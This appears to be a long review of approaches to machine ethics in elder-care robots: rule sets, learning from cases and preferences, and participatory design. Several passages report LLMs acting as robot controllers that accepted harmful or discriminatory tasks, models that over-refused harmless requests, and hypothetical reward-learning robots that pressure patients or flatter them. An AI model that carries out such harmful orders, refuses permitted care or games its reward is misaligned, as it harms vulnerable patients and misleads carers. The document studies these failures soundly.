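| Start of training | Room too warm and she has refused an open door: alert the nurse, close the door | – |
| Training | She is not exercising: show the next exercise after a minute | Too few repetitions: encourage her. Already encouraged: ask on screen what she wants. Physical problems from the exercise: suspend the session, alert the nurse |
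| Training | She complains of tiredness while exercising: encourage her | She prefers silence: do nothing |
| Any time | Somebody asks for her data: share them | No consent, or person not authorised: refuse and explain |
| Any time | She asks for food between meals: explain why she cannot eat now | Low glucose: give an approved snack, inform the nurse |
| Mealtime | She is not ready: remind her to eat | Asleep: wake her gently within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse. In REM sleep: let her sleep, inform the nurse. At risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar): alert the nurse |
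| Mealtime | She is ready: deliver the meal | She wants something outside her diet: explain, then deliver the meal. Good training results or great distress: deliver an approved alternative |

The order of the "unless" clauses matters more than a casual reader would guess. The program follows a logical analysis by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Their example is a robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Write C0 for the request, C1 and C2 for the two exceptions, and O0, O1 and O2 for the corresponding responses. The rule then becomes three statements:

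- If C0 and not C1, then O0.
- If C0 and C1 and not C2, then O1.
- If C0 and C1 and C2, then O2.

A later clause overrides an earlier one, but only if all the earlier conditions also hold. This works for the curtains because the user's distress matters only when her being undressed would otherwise keep them closed.

It works less well for exercise. The robot calls a nurse if a patient has done too few repetitions, has already had encouragement and is in pain. If she is in pain but has done all her repetitions, the first exception does not apply, so the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to stop the robot from interrupting a session when a patient merely lacks motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary programming, outside the rules, should deal with severe problems.

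The mealtime rule is harder to defend. In the printed order, the system calls a nurse for a risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat.

Calinescu and colleagues interpret such lists differently. For them, the outermost exception whose condition is true determines the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold, so the awake patient would get her nurse. The same wording can therefore make a robot behave in two different ways, and a nurse who approves the rule at a meeting may not expect the one that was built in. This weakens the argument from readability, unless the people at the meeting also work through some cases and confirm what the robot would do in each.

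To test the program, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules, and determined in advance which obligations the rules imposed in each. They simulated the robot's perception and actions on a small wheeled robot, while the enforcement program ran on a separate computer. The program produced the expected obligation in all 750 cases. The delay averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104, which is too short for someone waiting for a meal to notice.

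They also tried 110 artificial rule sets of up to 60 rules, with as many as 20 clauses each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. At the size of the largest published rule set they considered, which has 39 rules, evaluation took only about 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a care robot.

The perfect score means that the program follows its rules, but the rules may be wrong. For example, the first rule in the table, as printed, requires the robot to do nothing if it has not yet asked permission to keep the door open, which is when it ought to ask. This is probably a wording error, but a test that takes its expected answers from the same rule would pass a robot that stood still in front of the patient instead of asking.

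Four academics reviewed the rules and suggested useful changes, including the rule about tiredness. However, all four had published on SLEEC rules, and the researchers interviewed no patients or nurses. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so the rule "wake her within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse" has worked only in the model.

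### Rules without an agreed moral theory

Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, and robots built on the wrong one would repeat the same mistakes in every home. This is a serious objection to programming a robot to maximise utility, but a weaker one to SLEEC rules, which need no complete theory behind them. Townsend and colleagues start from several principles and draw on care regulations, professional guidance and social custom. They expect people to revise a principle when it gives a bad result in a particular context, and they write that applying one is "never mechanical".

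Townsend and colleagues propose a partial systematisation, in which people put in order the part of morality on which they can agree and leave the rest open. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that the robot should call for help if a woman is unconscious, though they would explain it differently. Discussion may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and Townsend and colleagues think people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

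A robot still has to act when such a conflict arises. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical care robot whose user does not want her medication. Obeying her respects her autonomy but may harm her, and much depends on how critical the medication is. In their approach, stakeholders make the choice beforehand using a decision ladder, a diagram that breaks a decision into information-processing steps. They then record the outcome as a rule with defeaters (conditions that override it) for the robot to execute. Michael and Susan Anderson's medication robot, by contrast, learned its ranking of duties from cases.

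To make the choice fairer, the researchers ask the stakeholders to imagine not knowing which of the affected people they will be, which is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The researchers explicitly do not claim that the resulting choice is morally correct. A user who disagrees with it can no longer complain that the robot follows the wrong theory, but she can ask who the stakeholders were and why their choice should bind her.

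### Facts that nobody listed

The frame problem is harder to answer. It began as a technical difficulty in logic-based AI, where a programmer who states what an action changes also seems to have to list everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers now use the name for a wider problem. Almost any fact may matter to a decision, and a machine cannot check them all, so it needs some way to tell which are relevant.

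New facts can quickly complicate ALMI's repaired rule. The woman on the floor may be doing stretching exercises, in which case she can tell the robot not to call. If she is wearing headphones, she does not hear the question, and the robot treats her as unresponsive. Her daughter may already be kneeling beside her with a telephone. The woman may also answer in her childhood language, which the speech recognition cannot process. A human carer would take in most of this at a glance, without having learned a rule for each case.

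The method handles exceptions with defeaters, which the team attaches to a rule written for the ordinary case. The team can add them as it thinks of them, without rewriting the principle behind the rule. But it can only add exceptions that somebody has thought of, and the robot must be able to detect when each one applies. "Unless a relative is already helping" is no use to a robot that cannot recognise a relative or tell whether she is helping. Calinescu and colleagues warn that distinguishing between subtly different situations can require more computing power than a robot has.

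Some conditions also fit badly into a yes-or-no form. The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", so a slight change in her voice could switch the robot to the opposite response. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose resolving ethical dilemmas by expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. A robot could then treat mild distress differently from panic. Somebody would still have to decide how much distress outweighs a given degree of exposure, and a nurse would probably find the resulting rule harder to read than one with a plain "unless".

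The frame problem matters less for a device with few possible actions, such as the watch, which has two. Rules also suit situations in which people largely agree on the right response and the device can pass unusual cases to a person. A robot that cooks, converses and watches for falls meets far more situations, so its designers have less reason to trust their list of exceptions.

### When to stop adding rules

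Nobody knows how to tell when a rule set is complete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they call for formal criteria for when a team can stop adding rules.

At present, a team stops when its members raise no new concerns, which depends heavily on who takes part. A night nurse, for example, might think of the headphones, or of the resident who always says she is fine. The checking tools do not remove this dependence. Kolyakov and colleagues explain that their software tests whether the rules prevent a harm that somebody has entered as a concern. It therefore cannot identify harms the team has missed.

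The program that enforces the rules also cannot detect gaps in them. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot as being in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule is triggered, on the assumption that the rule set is complete. They acknowledge that gaps in the rules can lead to unacceptable behaviour. If no rule covers what is happening to the patient, the program registers the same state as when all is well.

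Precise numbers can make a rule set look more finished than it is. ALMI's smoke rule allows two minutes for the emergency call, while the corresponding rule in Kolyakov and colleagues' paper allows five minutes. The tools can check whether a robot meets either deadline and whether the deadline conflicts with other rules, but choosing between the deadlines requires evidence about fires and emergency services.

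Supporters can answer that hospitals and care homes also work with incomplete rules and change them after something goes wrong. A robot's rules can improve in the same way, and the enforcement program makes this practical because it accepts a new rule set while the robot is running. A centre could also write a different rule just for a patient who hates being woken. Catrin Misselhorn's hybrid goes further and has the system learn how each user weighs the values.

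Any change to the rules can introduce a new fault, as the shortened ban on emergency calls did for the woman who wanted to be left alone. A centre that adds an exception would need to repeat the checks for conflicts and missing functions before the robot acts on it. Calinescu and colleagues regard it as an open problem how to change the rules during use without losing the guarantees from the design stage.

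Revision also depends on somebody noticing that a rule has failed. Relatives will notice a missed emergency call but are much less likely to notice that the robot too often urges a tired patient to carry on, so bad rules about small daily matters may go uncorrected the longest.

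## Learning moral behaviour from cases and preferences

A robot that learned from its patients' reactions could correct its small daily faults without waiting for a complaint. If a tired woman turns away whenever the robot urges her on, but resumes her exercises when it leaves her alone for a while, the software could learn to give her that time without anyone writing an exception for her.

Supporters of the bottom-up approach also make a more basic argument about what moral competence is. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, connects the approach with moral particularism, the view that there are no strict moral principles and that good moral judgement does not consist in applying any. Particularists often compare moral judgement to perception. An experienced nurse may see that one patient refuses her tablets because a new carer frightens her, while another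 refuses after careful thought because of the side effects. The nurse might be unable to state a rule that distinguishes the two cases, and any rule she did state could fail with the next patient. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, people acquire such judgement through upbringing and practice, so supporters conclude that a machine should also learn from examples.

An engineer can rely on the weaker claim that people often agree about a case even when they cannot agree on a principle. Anderson and Anderson (2014) hold in *GenEth* that most ethicists agree on which features matter and what should be done in many particular dilemmas. If so, a programmer can collect the ethicists' verdicts and use software to search for a common principle.

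Learning might also help in situations that designers did not foresee. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Supporters argue that the system can apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. A robot trained on hundreds of falls might respond sensibly to the woman wearing headphones, even without a rule about headphones. But it could do so only if its sensors detected the headphones and enough of those falls involved people who could not hear. Trial and error with real patients would be too dangerous, so much of the learning would have to take place in simulation or from records.

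### A principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made the best-known attempt to have a machine learn ethics from cases in elder care. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. AZoRobotics reported that when a patient refuses, the robot can weigh the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy.

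In this method, a program learns from cases how to weigh duties against each other. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested it in an early program called MedEthEx, which dealt with a type of medical dilemma involving three duties. The duties could combine in 18 ways, and ethicists' verdicts on four training cases were enough for the program to derive a principle that covered the remaining combinations.

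GenEth, the later and more general program, represents a dilemma entirely in whole numbers. For each duty, an action gets a positive score if it satisfies the duty and a negative one if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the action the ethicists prefer. Here is how this might work for a refusal of medicine, with invented scores for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order:

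| Refused medicine | Tell the nurse | Accept the refusal | Ethicists prefer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet she needs today | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Tell the nurse | (2, 2, −2) |
| Vitamin tablet | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | Accept | (0, −1, 2) |

For the heart tablet, telling the nurse scores two points better on both preventing harm and doing good, but two points worse on autonomy. GenEth also stores the reverse of each case as an example of a preference it must not reproduce.

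The learning technique is inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. GenEth starts with a principle so permissive that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until none of the reversed cases passes. If this also shuts out a genuine case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. For the two verdicts above, one principle that fits is:

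> One action is preferable to another if it is at least one point better at preventing harm, or if it is at most one point worse at preventing harm and at most one point worse at respecting autonomy.

The first clause makes the robot report the refused heart tablet. The second makes it accept the refusal of the vitamin, which causes no harm and gains two points for autonomy. The duty to do good no longer appears in the principle because it is not needed to tell the two cases apart.

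Suppose she refuses a painkiller, and telling the nurse is one point better at preventing harm but one point worse for autonomy. The first clause favours telling the nurse, and the second favours accepting the refusal. In GenEth's terms the two actions are equally preferable, so the robot may do either. The tie results from having only two training cases, not from an ethicist's judgement that this case is evenly balanced, and a third verdict could break it.

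The published example of a car that may take over from its driver shows a more dangerous gap. Anderson and Anderson give six cases and print the principle that GenEth derives from the first four. In the sixth, a person is standing in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The car should take control, but the principle, applied to the scores they give for this case, leaves the driver in control. Doing nothing scores two points better on the driver's autonomy and two points worse on preventing imminent harm, and the principle allows a loss of up to three points on harm. Adding the sixth case to the training set would correct this. Anderson and Anderson rightly describe the program's verdicts on untested cases as provisional.

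GenEth can, however, reveal when its description of a case leaves something out, a check that a team drafting rules in a meeting doesn't have. If two patients' refusals have identical scores, but the ethicists want the robot to accept one and report the other, GenEth detects a contradiction. Unless one of the verdicts is mistaken, the ethicists have to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or widen the range of scores for an existing one. They might realise, for example, that the second patient was confused about what the tablet was for.

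### Why Misselhorn calls this top-down

Misselhorn classifies the Andersons' elder-care software as top-down, although it learns from cases. The duties it weighs (autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm) come from Beauchamp and Childress's established textbook of medical ethics, and ethics experts supply the verdicts on the cases. The software derives general rules from these verdicts and applies them to every patient in the same way, even one who cares more than most about being left alone.

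The Andersons' system is bottom-up in deriving a principle from cases and top-down in having the robot apply that fixed principle. This matters for the particularist's argument because the method, although it starts from cases, works only if a nurse's perception can be reduced to a principle. Particularists hold that it cannot, and would treat the Andersons' cases as evidence against a rule rather than for one.

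Misselhorn also objects that three duties are too few for elder care. She would separate physical health from mental well-being and add dignity, bodily integrity and privacy. This criticism is less damaging to GenEth, which starts with no list of features and adds them as ethicists enter cases, but her complaint about rigidity still applies. Anderson and Anderson would probably regard some rigidity as an advantage, since they want principles to rest on a consensus of ethicists and do not think machines should make decisions where ethicists disagree. This restriction could exclude many decisions in elder care, such as how often to remind someone who dislikes reminders.

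### Weights from a user's own choices

A system can adapt to one person by learning from her choices between two options. The usual way to do this assumes that each option has a number of features, that she gives each feature a weight, and that she tends to choose the option with the higher weighted total. "Tends to" matters, because people are not perfectly consistent. The standard logistic formula, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two totals into a probability:

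> P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D is the weighted total of option A minus that of option B. If the totals are equal, D is 0 and the probability that she chooses A is one half. As D grows, that probability approaches 1.

Take the watch that guides a care-home resident to the dining room. The following figures are invented:

| Setting | Time lost on wrong routes per week | Unwanted nurse calls per week |
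|---|---|---|
| A: call after one failed prompt | 10 minutes | 5 |
| B: call after three failed prompts | 30 minutes | 1 |

Setting A saves 20 minutes but causes four more unwanted calls. This gives D = 2t − 4c, where t is the weight she gives to saving ten minutes and c is the weight she gives to avoiding one unwanted call. The software has no data about her yet, so it sets both weights to 0.5. D is therefore −1, and the formula gives a probability of about 27% that she will choose A.

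She chooses A. The software changes the weights so that they would have given this choice a higher probability. One common method changes each weight by the product of a small step size (say 0.1), the probability the software had given to the other option (0.73), and the chosen option's advantage on that feature (2 for time and −4 for calls). The weight for time rises to about 0.65 and the weight for calls falls to about 0.21. D is now 0.46, and the predicted probability of A has risen from 27% to 61%. Further choices move the weights again, usually by less as the predictions improve.

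Asking the same question repeatedly would teach the software very little about her other choices. Weights of t = 1 and c = 0.25 make D equal to 1 for these two settings, but so do weights of t = 3 and c = 1.25. Both sets of weights therefore predict that she will choose A about 73% of the time. Their predictions differ for another pair of settings, one of which saves ten minutes but brings three more unwanted calls. The first set predicts that she will choose that setting 56% of the time, and the second predicts 32%. A designer therefore has to vary the questions, which takes time and attention that the user may not have.

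The software can also learn from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, it uses observed actions or feedback to estimate which rewards would make that behaviour likely. If the resident regularly switches off the watch after a nurse has come, the software may infer that she dislikes the calls, although she may just as well dislike the strap.

Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, note that learning values from human actions generally requires a large amount of data on people's choices. Researchers have collected such data by asking crowds of people online about invented dilemmas, most famously the trolley problem, in which someone decides whom a runaway vehicle will hit. Liao and Muller think designers still need to understand the particular field and the people in it, and suggest writing scenarios for the specific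 application instead. The watch's designers would probably learn more from a few questions about prompts and nurse calls than from a very large set of answers about trolleys.

Even accurate weights describe only what the resident prefers, not whether the calls she welcomes are fair to the other residents. The weights may also go out of date if her wishes change, as they can in dementia. Misselhorn's hybrid therefore learns such weights only within a fixed framework of values.

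### Moral judgement in language models

Large language models acquire something like moral judgement without being given a list of duties to weigh. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including advice columns, court judgments, novels and abusive text. The model picks up patterns in how people talk about right and wrong. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and say which is better. The developer typically fits a scoring model to these comparisons with the same logistic formula as above, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also train models against written principles, so the result is not purely bottom-up.

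The watch's software learned two weights that a nurse could read, whereas a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, none of which stands for privacy or safety. The choices that shaped the model also came from the developer's raters, who are unlikely to have included the patient.

A language model can interpret an instruction that no engineer anticipated, which is why roboticists want to use it to plan a robot's actions. The researchers who ran the robot study discussed below had earlier found that larger models agree more closely with human moral judgements. However, a model that agrees with people when answering questions may still behave badly when it controls a robot, and researchers have begun to test its judgements and actions together.

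### Tests of language models as robot controllers

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested models with written prompts like those a robot's planning software might use. Disabled people appeared in these tests only as descriptions in a prompt, such as "wheelchair user" or "blind".

The researchers tested two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for discrimination. One prompt described a robot that needed help to cook dinner and could ask either of two people. They varied the descriptions of the people and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each. They also swapped the order of the two people, in case the model favoured whoever came first.

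With one exception, GPT-3.5 was more likely to ask somebody described as able-bodied or "normal" to cook, whatever the other person's disability. On average, its probability of choosing the nondisabled person was higher by 0.67 for cooking and by 0.98 for carrying a heavy box. It gave low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task. When asked to choose the robot's facial expression on seeing a person who was blind, paralysed or an amputee, it chose sadness or pity, depending on the person and the options offered. Mistral, by contrast, usually assigned the household jobs to disabled people. The two models had learned different patterns, and a designer of care robots would be unlikely to write down either as a rule.

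For safety, the researchers gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of tasks and asked whether each was acceptable and how feasible it was. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful. The number of harmful tasks that each chatbot rated acceptable was:

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (running Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
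| CoPilot (running GPT-4) | 1 |

All four models accepted the task of taking mobility aids away from their users, though the prompt did not say that the users had given permission. Care staff do sometimes move a walking frame out of the way at dinner, and text about care homes may well describe this as harmless. But someone who cannot walk without the frame then cannot leave the table, and Azeem and colleagues report that many wheelchair users compare breaking a wheelchair to breaking their legs. A model can easily miss this harm if people who rely on mobility aids wrote little of its training text.

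The chatbots' answers also depended heavily on wording, as they had learned which words people condemn more reliably than which acts those words describe. All four rejected "sexual predation" when the prompt used that label, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The researchers ran each safety prompt once per condition and counted a model as unsafe if it failed even once. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether to put a robot in somebody's home, but it is less useful for finding out whether training is improving, because a model with one failure is rated the same as a model with ten. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the journal version of the study, Azeem argues that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people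 should meet standards at least as high as those for a new drug or medical device.

### What newer models do

The chatbots of December 2023 are now several generations old. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Their test is closer to a care setting, but it differs from the earlier one, so the results do not show whether newer models would still take away a wheelchair.

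Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, and could combine 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The researchers gave it 270 harmful instructions, one at a time. Some were crude, such as pushing a patient out of bed, while others were to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

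On average, the models committed a violation in 54.4% of cases. The differences between families of models were large:

| Model family | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 13.5% |
| Gemini | 28.0% |
| GPT | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 63.4% |
| Gemma | 64.4% |
| Llama | 80.7% |

Later models violated the principles less often. An early-2024 version of GPT-3.5 violated them in 93.3% of cases, while the best model in the study did so in 6.3%. Among models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers learned in training), larger models and newer models tended to have fewer violations. These open models still had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for proprietary ones. An open model can run inside the home without sending a patient's data to an outside company, but a buyer who chooses one for privacy may get a robot that is easier to misuse.

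Training on medical material made no significant difference to the violation rate overall, so it apparently does not teach a model when to refuse an order. The rate fell in only seven of 14 comparisons between a medical model and the general model it came from.

A model could score well by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also tested a harmless rewrite of each instruction. The models wrongly refused 11.9% of these on average. Across all 72 models, refusal rates for harmful and harmless instructions were not correlated. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. When a robot in a patient's bedroom wrongly refuses a request, it also fails in its care, because she is entitled to what she asked for.

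The exact percentages are uncertain, and the ranking of the families is probably more reliable than any single figure. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. They also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so some models might do better in ordinary use. Some instructions are harmful only in certain contexts. One is to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which could be right if the speaker is a doctor.

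More importantly, the test measures whether a robot obeys an order that it should refuse, and most moral decisions in assistive technology do not involve such an order. When the wearer of the watch takes a wrong turning, nobody has told the watch what to do, and it could defensibly prompt her again or call a nurse. A model that refuses every harmful order in the set could still interrupt people too often or give in too quickly when a confused patient declines her tablets.

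### How predictable and readable a learner is

Misselhorn argues that bottom-up systems are unsuitable for use outside narrow, strictly controlled laboratory conditions. It is hard to tell when such a system has become capable of moral learning and how it will develop afterwards. This uncertainty may put users at risk, and they are less likely to accept the system's moral decisions if nobody can reconstruct how it reached them.

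A manufacturer can address the worry about development by stopping the robot's learning before delivery. Testers can then examine its fixed behaviour as they would any other machine's, but the robot can no longer adapt to its owner, which was one of the main reasons for having it learn. Fixed behaviour can also still be surprising. Nakao and Takemoto tried a simple safety measure on the 17 worst models, adding reminders to the prompt that the model should be responsible. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. For one small medical model, the same reminders raised the share of harmless instructions it refused from 7.0% to 96.3%, an effect an engineer could hardly have predicted from reading them.

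The strength of the opacity objection depends heavily on what the system has learned. Anderson and Anderson can trace each clause of a GenEth principle back to the cases that produced it, so a relative who asks why the robot called the nurse can see the verdict behind the call and dispute it. The watch's two weights are also readable. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its decision, but that explanation is another output of the same training and may not describe what determined the action. Misselhorn's restriction therefore seems too strict for a watch that learns two weights between fixed limits, but about right for a robot in which a language model alone decides whether a patient gets her medicine.

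### Learning what is rewarded

A learning system can also reproduce its data accurately and still behave badly. Suppose the watch learns when to call for help from records of when nurses stepped in. On understaffed nights, nurses who are busy with one resident leave others to wander for longer. The records include the delay but may not include the reason for it, so the watch learns that residents need less help at night. Even if the home later hired more night staff, the watch would still be trained on records from the shortage.

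Rewards raise a similar problem. A medication robot that receives a point for every dose taken earns the same point whether the patient agrees or gives in. It might learn to ask when she is drowsy, or to repeat the reminder until she swallows the tablet to be rid of it. Rewarding it for the patient's approval instead could teach it to accept every refusal with a pleasant remark. Raters who compare a language model's answers can likewise teach it to please people if they prefer answers that agree with them.

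Supporters reply that people who write rules have biases and blind spots too, and a rule about night-time calls could encode the same shortage of nurses. That is true, but someone who reads the rule may notice the bias. A team can also collect better data, for example by having nurses mark the occasions when they would have come sooner if they could. It can reward several things at once, such as doses taken and refusals respected, and run a learned planner underneath the kind of rule-enforcing program that De Sanctis and colleagues built.

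All these remedies require somebody to decide what counts as good behaviour before the robot learns it. The team must decide how many respected refusals are worth one missed dose. They cannot infer this from the patients' past behaviour, because the patients took both doses they wanted and doses they merely put up with.

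## Designing with the people affected

Supporters of the participatory approach want designers to consult the people affected early enough for them to say what a technology should be for and whether they want it at all. The designers of a medication robot, for example, would consult patients well before asking which doses they want.

Part of the case for participatory design is that the people affected know things designers may miss. A laboratory test would probably find nothing wrong with the button that calls for help on an emergency pendant, yet many pendants end up in drawers. Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne explain in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) that older people fear the stereotypes that come with wearing one. Older people could have told designers this before the first pendant went on sale. Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues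 report in *Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* (2026) that people abandon or never use around 30% of assistive devices. They add that researchers often blame this on designers who involved older people late, narrowly or not at all.

The other reason for participation is consent, which would matter even if participation never improved a product. A watch that tracks a resident all day changes how she lives, so she is entitled to a say in it even if an expert has better judgement. Disabled activists have long expressed this as "nothing about us without us", after generations of doctors, relatives and officials making decisions for them.

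The demand has a legal counterpart in Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It requires states to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, through their representative organisations, in laws and policies that implement the convention and in other decisions that concern them. The duty falls on states, so a private company that designs a wheelchair robot without meeting any wheelchair users does not itself breach the article. A government that funds the robot or buys it for public care homes would find it harder to argue that the article is irrelevant.

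Consent also justifies less in a design project than in a doctor's surgery. Twelve residents at a workshop can agree to a watch only for themselves, not for the thousands who may wear it later. At best they represent those people, so it matters who the residents are and how much they could decide.

### From consultation to ownership

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, from aggregating preferences mathematically to workplace democracy, and distinguishes four modes by the power participants have. The last column applies these modes to the care-home watch.

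| Mode | What participants do | What this could mean for the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Residents rank one, three or five failed prompts before a nurse call |
| Include | Deliberate about options that others have set | Residents and nurses discuss the three options and recommend one |
| Collaborate | Create possible designs | Residents propose that the watch first alert a friend down the corridor |
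| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Residents decide whether the home should have such watches at all, and how to go about finding out |

A resident asked to rank one, three and five prompts from a watch cannot use the ranking to say she would rather have no watch, and the data will still show a preference about prompts. Delgado and colleagues therefore ask what is "on the table" in every project, as well as why it involves people, whom it involves and in what form. They do not think participants should own every project, and a team that needs to know whether the print on a screen is large enough can reasonably just ask them.

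### What the main methods ask of people

Value sensitive design consists of three kinds of investigation, which the team repeats as the design develops. In the conceptual investigation, the team uses the literature and its own discussions to identify the stakeholders, the values at stake and the conflicts between those values. In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to find out what the stakeholders think. In the technical investigation, the team adjusts the design to support the values it has found. For the watch, the conceptual work might identify the other residents as stakeholders, and interviews might show that wearers mind the location message more than the prompts. The engineers could then try an alert that reveals the location only after a nurse accepts the call.

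The designers can run all three investigations themselves, so a project can follow value sensitive design faithfully without going beyond consultation. Moerenhout and colleagues object that the method is poorly equipped to tell a defensible ethical value from a preference. Interviews can show that most relatives want a hidden microphone in the bedroom, but not whether they should have one. Some critics would add general principles, such as the four used in medical ethics. That would bring back part of the top-down approach, along with the difficulty of getting from a principle to a design.

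Co-design goes further, because stakeholders and designers create the product together. Participatory design is closely related, but it grew out of workplace labour organising, and its practitioners explicitly try to equalise power between designers and everyone else. Delgado and colleagues note that co-design typically lacks this political element and focuses on a particular product. In an understaffed home, for example, a co-design group might produce a better watch, while a participatory design group might ask why the home has so few nurses.

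Embedded ethics puts an ethicist, or a whole ethics team, inside the group that develops the technology, to attend its meetings and raise problems. The Center for Neurotechnology worked with a dedicated ethics team for ten years. Moerenhout and colleagues point out that embedded ethics includes suggestions for involving stakeholders but no requirement to do so. Since an ethicist is not one of the people whose lives the device will change, the approach counts as participatory only if she brings those people in. Her position is also awkward because the company may be paying her, and it can ignore her advice and still advertise that an ethicist was on the team.

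### Four steps for a home-monitoring system

Moerenhout and colleagues combine elements of these methods in their Pathway for Integrating Ethics. They say that existing methods, including Dainow and Brey's ethics by design, lack stakeholder involvement, which is one of the problems they want to remedy. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Dainow and Brey do have the team ask outside stakeholders what problems they foresee, although those stakeholders cannot change the six values.

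In one fictional example, Helena is 81, has diabetes and lives alone. Since a fall put her in hospital, her two children have visited about every other week, but they cannot keep this up. They want a camera in her living room, a pill box that registers missed doses and a smart watch that lets them track her when she goes out. Helena refuses without giving her reasons. She is having a romance with a neighbour and is sure her children would disapprove. She often skips her morning tablets when she feels unwell, and she hopes the visits will continue. Her children angrily tell her to accept the monitoring or move into residential care.

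Suppose a company plans a monitoring system for people in Helena's position. In the first step of the pathway, the company's designers and one or more ethicists agree on how they will work together. Ideally, a grant or a central body pays the ethicists. If the company pays them, a contract should protect their independence, for example by allowing them to publish their findings as long as they don't reveal the company's technical secrets.

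The ethicists then identify the tensions by reviewing the literature systematically and discussing it with a small group. The group includes older people, relatives and care professionals, who can add concerns the literature has missed. The ethicists must also declare which moral framework guides their own judgement. This step ends with a short overview of the main conflicts and a set of cases much like Helena's.

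In the third step, a larger group discusses these cases and looks for solutions. Moerenhout and colleagues want the group to include people who reject such technology, as well as people who are poor, disabled, at risk of abuse or from ethnic minorities. Fictional cases help because a woman who would never mention her own lover in front of her son can still say what Helena's children have no right to see. The group might compare a camera with a motion sensor, or with software that interprets the images and passes on only a warning. The aim is a system people can adjust rather than one solution for everybody. For example, Helena could choose to share alerts about falls but not her comings and goings.

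In the last step, the designers build these options into a prototype. Some options will prove too expensive or technically impossible, and the ethicists help decide which to keep. The designers then take the prototype back to the stakeholders and consult the ethicists again whenever they update the product.

The pathway would probably have produced something better than the camera, but no device can solve all of Helena's problem. She wants her children to visit, and the better the monitoring works, the less reason they have to come. A group with real power over the project might conclude that Helena needs a lift into town more than a sensor. Moerenhout and colleagues prefer projects to begin from a need, but they also designed the pathway to work when a company already has a product in mind. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the ethicists could still bring about fundamental changes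 in that case.

They present the pathway as a proposal and report no project that has used it. They also concede that it does not remove the risk of tokenism, which means involving people for appearances while the same people keep making the decisions. A company could complete all four steps and then discard the recommendations, though publishing them would at least let outsiders notice.

### Workshops with a fixed procedure

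Some methods concentrate participation in a structured workshop. Researchers in Germany have used one of these, MEESTAR (a model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements), for assistive technology. Participants discuss a system under seven headings: care, autonomy, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-image. They consider individuals, organisations and society, and rate how serious each problem is on a four-step scale from harmless to unacceptable. A care worker can contest the rating of a fall detector's privacy risk, but the headings are set in advance, so MEESTAR combines participatory discussion with a top-down list.

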